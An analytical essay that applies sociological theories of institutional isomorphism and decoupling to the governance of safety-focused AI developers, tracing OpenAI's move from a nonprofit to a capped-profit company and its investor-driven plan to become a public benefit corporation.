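# Pressure toward conventional corporate governance in safety-focused AI organizations

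## Why organizations grow alike, and what an ordinary company looks like

Several organizations that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) began with the stated aim of making the technology safe. Their founders wanted more protection for that aim than an ordinary company gives, so they adopted unusual legal forms. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, and when it began taking investors' money in 2019, it capped their returns. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, gave a trust with no financial stake in the company the right to choose some of its directors. OpenAI has since moved closer to the usual pattern by removing its cap in 2025.

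According to a guide to the two companies' governance by the blogger jeanne-s (2026), the original reasoning was that a nonprofit could refuse to release a model it considered unsafe even if the refusal cost investors money, while a traditional company that did so ran a legal risk. If the companies lose their unusual structures, they may lose that freedom too. Whether this is happening, and why, is partly a question about AI and money, but sociologists had studied the same kind of change for decades before these companies existed.

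### The iron cage

In 1979 Walter Powell, newly hired at the Yale School of Management, noticed that students who came to campus in jeans and bright colors changed into white shirts and navy jackets when consulting firms sent recruiters (Harrison, 2024, *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*). He had already watched family-owned publishers become more alike as large corporations bought them. A colleague, Paul DiMaggio, had found that performance venues in nineteenth-century New England, which once offered both minstrel shows and Shakespeare, later settled into standard types. Their joint article, *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983, reprinted in 2000), starts from the question of what makes organizations so similar.

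"The Iron Cage Revisited" takes its title from Max Weber, the German sociologist who compared bureaucracy's hold on modern life to an iron cage. Weber traced the spread of bureaucracy to the market economy and the state. DiMaggio and Powell argued that the market had since become less important, and that the state and the professions now did most to make organizations alike, without necessarily making them more efficient. They called this process institutional isomorphism and said it occurs within an organizational field, the set of organizations that deal with and watch one another, including rivals, suppliers, investors, regulators and professional bodies. Once a field has formed, sensible people who try to improve their own organizations end up making them more like the others.

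DiMaggio and Powell described three pressures. One of them, coercive pressure, comes from those an organization depends on or must obey. They had seen it at WNET, New York's public television station, which relied on government money. When the Reagan administration sharply cut its funding, the station had good reason to conform and avoid upsetting its critics in Washington.

Mimetic pressure is the pull to copy organizations that look successful or legitimate when nobody knows what works. Consultants advised WNET, a television station with many small, autonomous departments, to adopt a more top-down structure that would make it seem modern. The station ended up looking like any other broadcaster. According to DiMaggio and Powell, consulting firms spread a few such models around the country as they move from client to client.

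Normative pressure comes from shared training, careers and professional standards, which teach people what a proper organization looks like, or a proper recruit. The Yale students fit here, since they already knew what a consultant wears. (The recruiters also held the jobs, so there was some coercion in it too. Real cases are seldom pure.)

*The iron cage revisited* predicts that organizations will become more alike when they depend on a single source of resources, when their goals are unclear, when their technology is uncertain, when they hire on academic credentials, and when they have many dealings with the state. DiMaggio and Powell did not test these hypotheses, according to AcaWiki's summary of the article, but other researchers later did.

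AI developers meet these conditions to an unusual degree. Training a leading model takes money and computing hardware on a scale that only a few investors and suppliers can provide. The developers' goals are very unclear. OpenAI's stated mission is that artificial general intelligence should benefit "all of humanity", and Anthropic's refers to humanity's long-term benefit. Financial results don't measure progress toward either. Developers have no settled method for making a highly capable model safe. They recruit researchers heavily from the same doctoral programs, and governments both regulate them and buy from them. If DiMaggio and Powell were right, conformity among AI developers should be strong.

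The theory predicts that organizations in a field will come to resemble one another, but not that they will come to resemble an ordinary company. If every AI developer copied Anthropic and set up a trust to choose directors, that would also be isomorphism, and it would lead away from conventional governance. So besides finding that AI organizations have grown alike, researchers need to find out which model they were copying and who presented it to them as an example.

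### Structure on paper and structure in use

An organization can also conform on paper only. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, separated an organization's formal structure (its chart of offices, policies and declared goals) from the work people there do every day. They argued that much formal structure exists because courts, professions and the public treat it as the mark of a responsible organization. A firm puts up No Smoking signs, enforced or not, because without them it could be accused of negligence. It hires economists whose analyses reassure investors and give managers a defense if the plan fails, even if nobody reads or believes them. Meyer and Rowan called these accepted practices "myths" because people take them for granted without checking the results, not because they are false.

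When the formal structure an organization is expected to have conflicts with its work, close inspection would only document its failures. In decoupling, an organization keeps that structure for the sake of legitimacy but makes its actual decisions on another basis, and people inside and outside avoid looking too closely at the gap. Hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's example, speak of treating patients and try to ignore their cure rates. Meyer and Rowan did not consider decoupling fraud. Staff often work informally and in good faith to make things turn out well.

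Their article also warns that those who adopt a new kind of organizational structure "bear considerable costs in legitimacy", however well it works, because they have no ready-made justification to offer. The founders of an AI company must explain to every new investor why returns are capped, but nobody asks them to explain why shareholders elect the board.

In Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling, organizations look conventional but behave otherwise. A safety-focused AI company might do the reverse, keeping an unconventional trust or nonprofit because employees, regulators and the public like it, while its executives make decisions much as executives anywhere would. Counting trusts and nonprofits would therefore not show how conventionally these companies are run.

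### Money and self-interest

A skeptic will say that this sociology isn't needed to explain the pressure. Advanced AI is very expensive, investors want profitable terms, and an organization that refuses those terms falls behind. This is the theory of competitive isomorphism, which holds that organizations grow alike because only efficient or well-funded forms survive.

The idea belongs to organizational ecology, a school that borrows its models from population biology. Its main assumptions, as Haveman and David (2008) set out in *Ecologists and Institutionalists*, are that the core features of organizations change slowly, if at all, and that trying to change them diverts resources and raises the risk of failure. Among young high-technology firms in California, for instance, those that altered their basic approach to employment grew more slowly in market value and failed more often. Variety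 therefore shrinks mainly because some kinds of organization die out.

The strict version of this explanation, in which unusual organizations die and ordinary ones replace them, does not fit OpenAI, which survived and changed its form. A looser version is more plausible and is the one worth testing. In it, leaders see that they cannot raise money on the present terms and change the terms before the company fails.

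Forty years after the article, Powell (2023) summarized its argument in a lecture also titled *The Iron Cage Revisited*. He said that organizations in the same niche become similar because of competition when it is fierce and selection on performance is intense. Coercive, mimetic and normative pressures explain similarity where this condition does not hold. Competition among AI developers is clearly fierce, but it is much less clear that it selects on governance, since customers choose a model for its quality and price, and few could say who elects the developer's board. Competition affects the board mostly through investors.

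The explanations become harder to separate when the pressure comes from investors. Powell conceded in the same lecture that coercive isomorphism "sounds like" resource dependence, the idea that organizations yield to whoever controls the resources they need. An investor who will fund a company only if it removes its cap on returns is applying coercive pressure, but is also an ordinary participant in a market for capital. Meyer and Rowan expected organizations with approved, prestigious structures to obtain loans and investments more easily, which would make looking legitimate one way to raise money.

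Investors' motives are easier to identify when we know whether a demand affects their earnings. A cap on returns directly limits what they can earn, which is enough to explain why they want it removed. But if they insist on a customary committee or a standard charter with no reason to think it will change their earnings, habit and legitimacy at least partly explain the demand.

Leaders may also want the change for themselves. Executives' shares are worth more when returns are uncapped, and a nonprofit that loses its authority can no longer dismiss them. If leaders act on these interests, the conversion should be one-sided. Executives should welcome unlimited returns but resist giving shareholders the usual power to replace them, whereas investors would normally want both.

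The timing of a change is some guide to which of these causes is at work. If the company needed capital, the change should coincide with a funding round and appear in the investors' terms. A change made when the company has plenty of money, soon after a rival made the same one, looks more like imitation. If it follows the arrival of directors or lawyers from conventional firms, professional norms are a more likely cause. Adopting features that no investor asked for is stronger evidence against the purely financial explanation, because the company must be responding to something else. Changes that give votes or shares to executives and bring investors nothing point to self-interest.

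Structures that are never used suggest decoupling, but a power can influence people without being exercised. Executives who know that a trust could replace the board may take care not to provoke it, and outsiders cannot tell whether the executives are being cautious or the trust is irrelevant. The informative cases are those in which a body had both the power and a clear reason to act, but these are rare and happen mostly in private.

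### The ordinary company and two departures from it

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, as are a large share of big American corporations. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* places a company's business under the direction of a board rather than its owners, except where the law or the company's charter, its founding document, provides otherwise. Stockholders elect the directors at an annual meeting, where they have their "biggest voice", according to H2O's *DGCL Sec. 211*, part of an open legal casebook. The directors appoint the chief executive and can dismiss them. Stockholders' returns have no upper limit. Together these arrangements make up conventional corporate governance.

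Directors of a conventional company may consider employees, customers or the public only to the extent that doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests, according to the law firm Cooley's note *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026). A conventional board could still hold back a dangerous model on the ground that an accident would ruin the company, and courts generally presume that directors make such business judgments properly. But the board could not openly accept a lasting loss to shareholders for the sake of everyone else.

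The public benefit corporation, or PBC, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit, loosens that last restriction. The Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024) requires its board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. Delaware created the form in 2013, but its courts gave directors little guidance on this balancing until July 29, 2026, the date of the first ruling on their duties, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues' *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). The case concerned a sale of control, in which directors of a conventional company must seek the highest price reasonably available. The court held that PBC directors need not pursue that price to the exclusion of the public benefit and the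 people affected, according to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026).

The ruling confirms that a PBC board may put the mission ahead of some money, but does not require it to put the mission first. The rest of the company stays ordinary. Stockholders still elect the directors unless the charter says otherwise, and returns are still unlimited. As jeanne-s explains, only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue over neglect of the mission, and they have the most to lose if the suit succeeds. Leaving the form is also fairly easy, since Delaware in 2020 abolished the special supermajority vote for converting into or out of it. PBCs are now common enough that becoming one may be partly a conventional choice. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen that trade on public markets or plan to soon.

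A mission body goes further than a PBC. It is a trust or nonprofit that protects a company's mission and has the right to choose some or all of its directors. This right usually comes from a special voting share, which carries defined voting rights out of proportion to its economic value. Anthropic's trust holds stock that pays no dividends but elects directors. At OpenAI, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's board. A mission body is meant to address a weakness of the PBC, whose directors must legally balance several interests but depend for their jobs on people with a stake in only one of them. How well it does so depends on the people in the trust or nonprofit and the rules that protect them.

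### Five questions

An organization can be ordinary in one respect and unusual in another, and in the same year it can become more ordinary in some respects and less so in others. We can track these changes separately by asking five questions.

1. Who elects most of the directors? In a conventional company the shareholders do. "Most" matters, because a mission body that fills two seats out of seven can argue its case and lose every vote.
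2. Whose interests must the directors serve? The usual answer is the stockholders'. A PBC's directors balance three sets of interests, and a nonprofit's board has no stockholders to answer to at all.
3. Are returns to investors limited? Almost no ordinary company limits them. OpenAI's early investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that was to go to the nonprofit.
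4. Who can change the rules? A trust that shareholders can rewrite protects the mission until enough of them want something else. The conventional answer is that the board proposes a change to the charter and the stockholders vote on it.
5. Who can stop a model's release? Ordinarily this is the chief executive's decision, with the board above. It is the most practical of the five questions and probably the hardest to answer from documents, since a launch decision may take days and replacing a board takes far longer. A committee with a written right to halt a release still has to learn of the danger in time, and then be willing to use the right against colleagues who want to ship.

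## What studies of other fields found

Few researchers have tested DiMaggio and Powell's main claim, now more than forty years old, that organizations in a field grow alike. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017) reviewed the literature in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* and found that in most studies, researchers assume this claim and examine how a particular practice spread from one organization to the next. But a practice can spread widely without making organizations similar overall. Even if every large bank has an ethics code, the banks may still differ in almost everything else.

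### Cities and colleges

One of the earliest tests was Tolbert and Zucker's 1983 study of civil service reform in American cities between 1880 and 1935. The reform replaced political patronage with formal rules for hiring and promoting city staff. Cities adopted it quickly where the state required it and slowly elsewhere. Before about 1915, a city's own characteristics predicted whether it would adopt the reform without a state requirement, which suggests that the early adopters had local problems to solve. After that, the same characteristics predicted very little. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that later cities adopted the reform because a respectable city government was by then expected to have it.

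However, nobody observed those later cities seeking legitimacy. Tolbert and Zucker inferred the motive because the other predictors had stopped predicting adoption, and Boxenbaum and Jonsson point out that rival explanations fit the same pattern. Late adopters may have learned from the early ones that the reform worked. Kennedy and Fiss challenged the two-stage account in 2009, finding that early and late adopters expected to gain both efficiency and legitimacy. When an organization adopts a practice is therefore weak evidence of its motive.

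*Exploring the limits of the new institutionalism* (Kraatz and Zajac, 1996) reports the most damaging result for the theory. It followed 631 private liberal arts colleges from 1971 to 1986. The norm among them was a broad education that didn't prepare students for a particular job. Students increasingly wanted job training, and many colleges responded by adding professional and vocational programs. Student demand and local economic and demographic conditions strongly predicted which colleges changed. The colleges became less alike over the period, and they generally did not copy the most prestigious among them. Those that broke the norm did not lose enrollment and were no more likely to close, and they often did better.

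Postrel (2007), in *In Which I Rise to the Bait*, argued that colleges are a particularly fair test of DiMaggio and Powell's theory, because the two had used universities as their model of a field that constrains its members.

Still, Kraatz and Zajac measured what colleges taught, and a college can open a business program without changing its board of trustees. The top of an organization may behave differently from its products. In 1987, Meyer, Scott and Strang found that American schools were more similar in their higher levels of administration than in the lower ones, which were closer to the classroom. AI companies could likewise compete with very different products while their boards came to look the same.

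Results also depend on how researchers measure similarity. In a study of public organizations in the United Kingdom, Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge separately measured whether organizations changed in the direction their environment demanded and whether they became more alike, which other researchers had often conflated. They found high conformity on the first measure and much lower conformity on the second. If organizations start at different points and all move the same amount toward the approved model, they have all complied but are no more alike than before. OpenAI could therefore become much more conventional without coming to resemble Anthropic.

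### How strong the three pressures are

Any single field may be an exception, so it helps to pool the results. In their working paper *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, Heugens and Lander (2007) statistically combined 234 results from 51 studies in what they believed was the first meta-analysis of this research. Of these results, 184 concerned the link between one of the three pressures and conformity, and the other 50 concerned whether conformity benefited organizations. The table gives the average correlation for each pressure, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The last column gives the range that they estimated contains 80% of the true correlations.

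| Pressure | Results pooled | Average correlation with conformity | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | 56 | 0.07 | −0.16 to 0.30 |
| Mimetic | 89 | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Normative | 39 | 0.10 | −0.09 to 0.28 |

All three averages are positive and statistically significant, but small. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variation in how far organizations conform. The working paper describes imitation as the strongest of the three pressures, although the paper's average for normative pressure is slightly higher. Imitation has the most consistent effect. Its range stays above zero, whereas the other two pressures had no effect or the opposite effect in some settings and a fairly large effect in others.

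Heugens and Lander separated conformity in policies from conformity in formal structure. Dependence on others for resources had a correlation of 0.21 with conformity in policies and practically zero (0.002) with conformity in structure. The figure for structure is based on only eight results, so it could easily be wrong. If it is right, it suggests that organizations often satisfy their funders by changing what they do while leaving their formal structure alone. An AI company that rewrote its charter for its investors would be going further than most of the organizations in these studies.

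Studies that compared organizations at one moment found stronger effects than those that followed them over time. The difference was about 0.11, which is larger than any of the averages in the table. Heugens and Lander took this as a hint that organizations converge in episodes and drift apart in between. The difference may instead reflect a weakness of single-moment studies, which cannot distinguish organizations that grew alike from those that were alike from the beginning. Effects were also weaker for private organizations than for public ones, and weaker for American organizations than for those elsewhere. Both findings suggest that private American companies would conform less.

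*Structure! agency! (and other quarrels)*, the version of the analysis that Heugens and Lander published in 2009, describes the influence of social structure on organizations as "weak". The 2007 working paper found fairly solid evidence that conforming improved reputations but mixed evidence that it lowered costs or raised market values, while the 2009 version reported gains of both kinds. That fits Meyer and Rowan's expectation that approved structures attract resources, although successful organizations may simply find it easier to conform.

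Nearly half of the 184 results on the three pressures concern imitation. In 1999, Mizruchi and Fein reviewed how researchers were using DiMaggio and Powell's article and also found that imitation got far more attention than the other two pressures. They thought this was partly because explanations based on power were out of favor among North American social scientists. Boxenbaum and Jonsson add that imitation is easier to study with statistics, because a researcher can count how many organizations have already adopted a practice and see whether the count predicts who adopts it next.

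The number of earlier adopters rises whatever the cause of adoption. Suppose ten companies set up audit committees, one after another, because the same pension fund insists on it. The later companies adopt after several others have done so, and a study that measures only imitation will conclude that they copied one another. The same would happen if one law firm had advised all ten. Outsiders who write about AI companies can make a similar mistake, because they can see that a company published a policy a few months after its rival did, but they seldom see what investors asked for in private.

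### Pressures that drive organizations apart

In *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, Beckert argues that each of the pressures toward similarity can also produce divergence, and that the task is to explain when each outcome occurs. Most of his examples are countries, but he sees no reason why organizations should behave differently.

Power is the clearest example of a pressure that can make institutions more or less alike, depending on what the powerful party wants. After the Second World War, the United States imposed democratic reforms on Germany and Japan that resembled its own institutions. Colonial rulers had at least as much power over their colonies, but they built institutions there that differed sharply from those at home, especially in political rights, because similarity was not in their interest. By the same logic, an investor who is content with the expected profits may have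 no reason to care whether a trust chooses the directors.

Professional norms make organizations alike only when the professionals share them. American occupation authorities brought antitrust law to Germany with the help of a small group of German economists, whom they trained further and sent on visits to the United States. But in the nineteenth century, France, Britain and the United States organized their railways quite differently despite facing similar problems, because policymakers in each country had their own idea of how to regulate an industry.

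People must also find a model acceptable before they copy it. In the early twentieth century, German lawmakers rejected a British-style estate tax because they thought it foreign to Germany, with little discussion of how much revenue it would raise. An organization can also define itself by the models it refuses to copy. Beckert notes another motive for imitation, which has little to do with uncertainty. After 1989, Eastern European politicians sometimes presented their proposals as copies of a respected foreign or historical model to allay suspicion that they had designed the rules for their own benefit. Executives who stand to gain from a new corporate structure have the same reason to call it standard practice.

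Beckert adds a fourth mechanism, competition, which DiMaggio and Powell had deliberately left out. Competition pushes firms toward the same form when they sell nearly identical goods and compete on cost. When firms can differentiate themselves, it encourages each to find a niche, which is roughly what the liberal arts colleges did. An AI company whose customers or staff care about safety might therefore keep an unusual structure for commercial reasons.

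Beckert argues persuasively that organizations can diverge, but he does not estimate how often they do. His argument also makes the theory harder to test. If coercion can make organizations either more or less alike, neither outcome is evidence against the theory unless someone has said beforehand which to expect. Boxenbaum and Jonsson similarly complain that researchers have been so vague about which features should become similar, and at what level, that the original proposition is hard to prove false.

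### When the structure is only for show

The evidence on decoupling is more concrete, and much of it concerns the governance of large companies. In the 1990s Westphal and Zajac studied long-term incentive plans for chief executives, which were supposed to tie pay to results. Companies that announced such plans late, after the plans had become expected, were less likely than early adopters to put them into practice. Westphal and Zajac later found that a company's market price rose when it adopted an approved practice, whether or not it carried the practice out.

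Westphal and Zajac found, according to Boxenbaum and Jonsson, that companies were more likely to announce share buyback programs and then not follow through when top executives had power over the board. This was also more common when the executives had done it before or had ties to companies that had. Firms that depended on people who cared strongly about good corporate governance were less likely to adopt its standards only on paper. Public commitment is a poor guide to whether a company has changed, since Fiss and Zajac found that the companies that had not changed their structures proclaimed their conformity most fervently.

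A structure created for show can gain real influence. American employers set up equal-opportunity offices in response to civil rights law, in many cases as a gesture. Edelman found that the people hired to run them took the job seriously, worked out what compliance should mean and gradually changed how the employers behaved. Such a structure can also do harm. Maclean and Behnam describe a company whose compliance program had no influence on its sales staff but made the company look respectable while improper selling spread, until the scandal was too large to contain. A safety committee or trust with little initial influence could develop in either direction, depending partly on who sits on it and whether they have enough information to act.

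Bromley and Powell added in 2012 that an organization may carry out a procedure in full and still not achieve its purpose, because the procedure is poorly suited to it. A university, for example, can diligently measure teaching quality with an instrument that everyone there knows is bad. Wijen later argued that this is most likely in fields where outsiders cannot easily tell what works, and that strict compliance can make it worse by removing the flexibility to try something else. AI safety is such a field. A company may follow its written safety policy exactly and remain unsafe if the policy requires the wrong tests.

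### Organizations with a mission and a business

Hybrid organizations, which combine a social mission with a business, are a closer comparison than colleges or large corporations for a company that means to protect humanity and also make money. Their typical danger is mission drift, in which commercial goals gradually displace social ones without anyone deciding that they should. For example, a lender to the poor may find that larger loans to better-off customers are cheaper to manage, and so make a few more of them every year.

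The best-known study is of microfinance, the business of making very small loans to poor people. In 2010 Battilana and Dorado compared two Bolivian organizations, BancoSol and Caja Los Andes, which had grown out of nonprofits in the 1990s and become commercial lenders. Both had to combine the outlook of a development charity with that of a bank, with no established model to follow, and they took opposite approaches to hiring.

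BancoSol recruited some people from banking and others from social and development work, hoping that commitment to the shared mission would unite them. Instead, the two groups disagreed about what a good loan officer should do, and the conflict became serious enough to disrupt the organization. Los Andes preferred recruits with little work experience, trained them on the job, and concentrated on doing the lending well. These employees had no loyalty to an earlier profession, and Los Andes's combination of mission and business proved more stable than BancoSol's.

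Battilana and Dorado concluded that a hybrid needs an identity that its members share, and that early hiring and training policies do most to create one. They studied only two cases, so they could not rule out other causes. For example, Los Andes opened later and could learn from BancoSol's troubles. The finding is still useful because the two organizations had such similar aims and settings. It implies that part of the danger comes from the staff, and that no clause in a charter can prevent that part. AI companies may find it hard to act on this, because they need experienced researchers and, as they grow, experienced managers and salespeople. They can hardly hire only beginners.

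Organizations that start as businesses can also take on features of a charity. In a 2013 study, Pache and Santos examined four French social enterprises that employed people who had trouble finding work. The enterprises adopted some practices intact from charities and others from businesses, rather than compromising between the two sets of demands or pretending to meet them. Those with commercial origins were at first distrusted in the field, and they adopted more charity practices to gain acceptance. An AI company's trust or nonprofit may serve the same purpose.

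### What to expect of AI companies

On average these pressures are weak, so it would be rash to predict that every safety-focused AI company will end up with an ordinary board. But the averages come from hospitals, schools, newspapers and banks, few of which had to keep raising very large sums from a small number of investors. Coercive pressure also varied more between settings than imitation did, and it is likely to be strong in AI.

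If the earlier findings apply to AI companies, these companies would copy one another's policies more readily than their charters. Investors would oppose the terms that limit their earnings and be more tolerant of the rest. An unusual structure would last longest where it helps the company recruit or sell. Where executives dominate the board, the structure would be more likely to remain formally in place than to be used. Several of these predictions could be wrong, so they are worth testing.

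There are too few AI companies to test the competing explanations statistically. Kraatz and Zajac had fifteen years of data on 631 colleges, but only a handful of AI developers have ever had a mission body, and each has changed its structure a few times at most. These cases are also not independent, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Three sociological pressures, competition and the executives' own interests are all possible explanations, so there are about as many explanations as companies.

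A few cases can still refute a sweeping claim. A single company that raised capital on a very large scale while its mission body kept real authority over the board would show that capital does not make ordinary governance inevitable. Close study can also provide evidence about why organizations changed, which the large samples lacked. Tolbert and Zucker had to guess why the later cities adopted civil service rules, but lawsuits, regulators' letters and securities filings sometimes record who asked an AI company for a change and what they offered in return.

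These records overrepresent companies that survived and became famous. A founder who proposed a stricter structure, found no investors and gave up would leave almost no record. If competition works mainly by preventing such organizations from starting, a study of OpenAI and Anthropic will underestimate its effect.

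## Investors and the end of OpenAI's capped returns

OpenAI's founders first tried to do without investors. In December 2015, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and three others announced a nonprofit research venture and said they intended to put $1 billion into it over time (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025). Altman admitted he had very little experience with nonprofits, but he liked the idea of owing no duty to shareholders.

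Far less money arrived. OpenAI (2024) puts the total at $137 million in cash, plus free or discounted computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In 2017 OpenAI asked Microsoft for about 10,000 servers to train a system that could beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft executive told Satya Nadella, the chief executive, that the cost made it a "non-starter", according to court documents that GeekWire examined. OpenAI took the project to Google.

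Musk later sued OpenAI over its turn to profit, and the case went to trial in 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk's lawyer told the jury that by 2017 OpenAI clearly needed more money and that the founders eventually settled on a for-profit arm to support the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company, with himself owning more than half, and had stopped giving $5 million a quarter while the founders were still discussing it. The two sides agreed on little besides the shortage of donations, so it was probably real. It came from both rising costs and the withdrawal of a major donor in a quarrel over control.

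### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. OpenAI (2019) explained that it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing and on attracting and keeping talented people, and that it knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise that much and still serve its mission. At the time it estimated that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, would cost around $10 billion.

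The new company's structure protected the mission in two ways. First, the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of the board's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors agreed in writing that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole investment. Second, investors' returns were capped at an agreed multiple of their original investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. Either protection could exist without the other, and OpenAI eventually gave up the cap but kept nonprofit control.

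The first investors put in more than $130 million. A trial exhibit lists $50 million each from Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's foundation, $20 million from the University of Michigan and $10 million from a Y Combinator fund, according to The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI before ChatGPT*. Vinod Khosla told Fortune (2026) that the investment valued OpenAI at $1 billion and was twice the size of any first check he had written in 40 years. He sent his fund's backers a letter of apology, the only one in the firm's history, because he knew the deal looked foolhardy. The letter is a small example of the loss of legitimacy that Meyer and Rowan expected from unfamiliar structures, although a research lab with no clear commercial model would have been hard to defend in any legal form.

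### How the cap worked

For this first round, the cap was 100 times the investment. An investor received what the stake earned up to the cap, and the nonprofit received the rest.

The Y Combinator fund's $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion to the fund. If the stake earned $400 million, the fund would keep all of it. If it earned $3 billion, the fund would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. With ordinary shares, the fund would keep the full $3 billion, and the nonprofit would have only what its own shares earned.

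Some people thought the cap was too high to limit returns much. TechCrunch pointed out in 2019 that a $10 million investment would have to earn $1 billion before the cap had any effect. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote to colleagues that year that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and neither very constraining nor very altruistic. According to The Mendocino Voice, Musk testified that capped investments suited a charity unless the caps were so high that profits were effectively unlimited.

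But OpenAI grew enough for the cap to matter. An investor who bought in at a $1 billion valuation, and whose percentage was never diluted by the company issuing new stakes, would reach 100 times their investment at a valuation of $100 billion. OpenAI passed that valuation in 2024, and in March 2026 investors valued it at $852 billion. Dilution would have delayed reaching the cap, but probably not by enough to make it irrelevant. The trial exhibit gives Michigan's $20 million a "target redemption value" of $2 billion. That is exactly 100 times the investment, so it is more likely to be the cap set in 2019 than the stake's current value. The Next Web interpreted it as the current value.

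Later investors had lower caps, which OpenAI negotiated with each of them. Microsoft was not part of the 100-times round, Fortune (2019) noted at the time. By 2021 Altman was saying the cap was in "single digits", according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. The post suggests that OpenAI is better described as a company that tends to negotiate profit caps than as a capped-profit company. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, about seven times its investment of about $13 billion.

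Microsoft's cap was also due to rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year, according to California Insider. A cap that rises 20% a year doubles in less than four years, and a stake that starts below it and grows more slowly will never reach it. So OpenAI had agreed to loosen the cap for its largest investor, without changing its legal form, well before it abolished caps for everyone.

### Microsoft's money

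Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Its first investment made up 85% of what OpenAI's limited partners had contributed, and major decisions, including changes to the company's structure, needed approval from partners who had contributed a majority of the capital. Microsoft therefore had an effective veto over OpenAI's legal form. OpenAI kept both the cap and the nonprofit's control in the years when it depended most heavily on one investor, although DiMaggio and Powell argue that dependence on a single source of resources should make an organization conform. Fan and Nguyen note that Microsoft lacked the board seat that a startup's lead investor would normally insist on.

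Hood's email suggests why Microsoft was content. She expected Microsoft to make most of its money from OpenAI by selling it cloud computing, and that income had no cap. This fits Beckert's point that a powerful party presses for similarity only when similarity serves its interests.

Microsoft's money changed what OpenAI worked on. In 2019 OpenAI said it was concentrating on new technology rather than commercial products and hoped to put off working out how to earn a return until it had built safe AGI. OpenAI says that by 2020 it had to show it could earn revenue sooner if it was to raise more capital, so it built its first product. In 2022 its most-cited internal goal was $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice president. She testified that Altman had called the target important for keeping Microsoft's investment. Heugens and Lander had found the same pattern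 in other fields, where funders influenced organizations' policies rather than their formal structure.

### Money with a deadline

Investors who came in from 2024 made their money conditional on a change in OpenAI's structure. That October, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia. They received convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares if certain conditions are met. According to Reuters' *OpenAI closes $6.6 billion funding haul with investment from Microsoft and Nvidia* (2024), the conditions were that the nonprofit board would no longer control the company and that OpenAI would remove the cap on returns. Reuters' sources said investors could take back their money or renegotiate the valuation if OpenAI did not make the changes within two years. The Peak, citing documents seen by the New York Times,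 reported that the money would become debt.

In March 2025 SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, agreed to lead a much larger funding round. Its condition, given in *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), was that OpenAI complete "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall", the order in which a company pays its investors and owners. OpenAI's waterfall included the caps and the nonprofit's claim to whatever lay above them. The condition did not mention governance, whereas Fan and Nguyen had described the 2024 money as contingent on a new governance structure.

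| Round | Money | What OpenAI had to change | Deadline | If it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | Nonprofit control and the cap on returns | Two years | Investors could reclaim the money or renegotiate the valuation (Reuters); it would become debt (The Peak) |
| March 2025 | Up to $40 billion, of which SoftBank planned to pass $10 billion to co-investors | The waterfall | End of 2025, or early 2026 in certain circumstances | The second payment, of up to $30 billion, would fall to $10 billion from SoftBank |

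NBC Philadelphia's *OpenAI funding round could be cut by $10 billion* put the possible loss at $10 billion, probably because co-investors could still have added to SoftBank's smaller second payment. In that case, the round would have shrunk from $40 billion to $30 billion, and SoftBank's share from $30 billion to $20 billion. PYMNTS reported that a larger amount, roughly $19 billion of equity financing, depended on the restructuring. GeekWire wrote in its account of the court records that the SoftBank funding could not proceed without the conversion, but SoftBank's own terms allowed a good part of it to proceed.

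### The plan to end nonprofit control

Between these two rounds, on December 27, 2024, OpenAI published its plan to turn the for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would receive shares at a valuation set by independent advisers, hire its own leaders and staff, and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said that investors wanted to back it but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

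Investors stood to gain more than the removal of the cap. Under the old terms, they would have received none of the profits from AGI because of how OpenAI planned to license it, and Fortune (2024) expected that exception to change as well. OpenAI complained that its structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who financed the mission, which a PBC's directors must do. Ordinary shares would also make it possible to list the company on a stock exchange, where early investors could sell.

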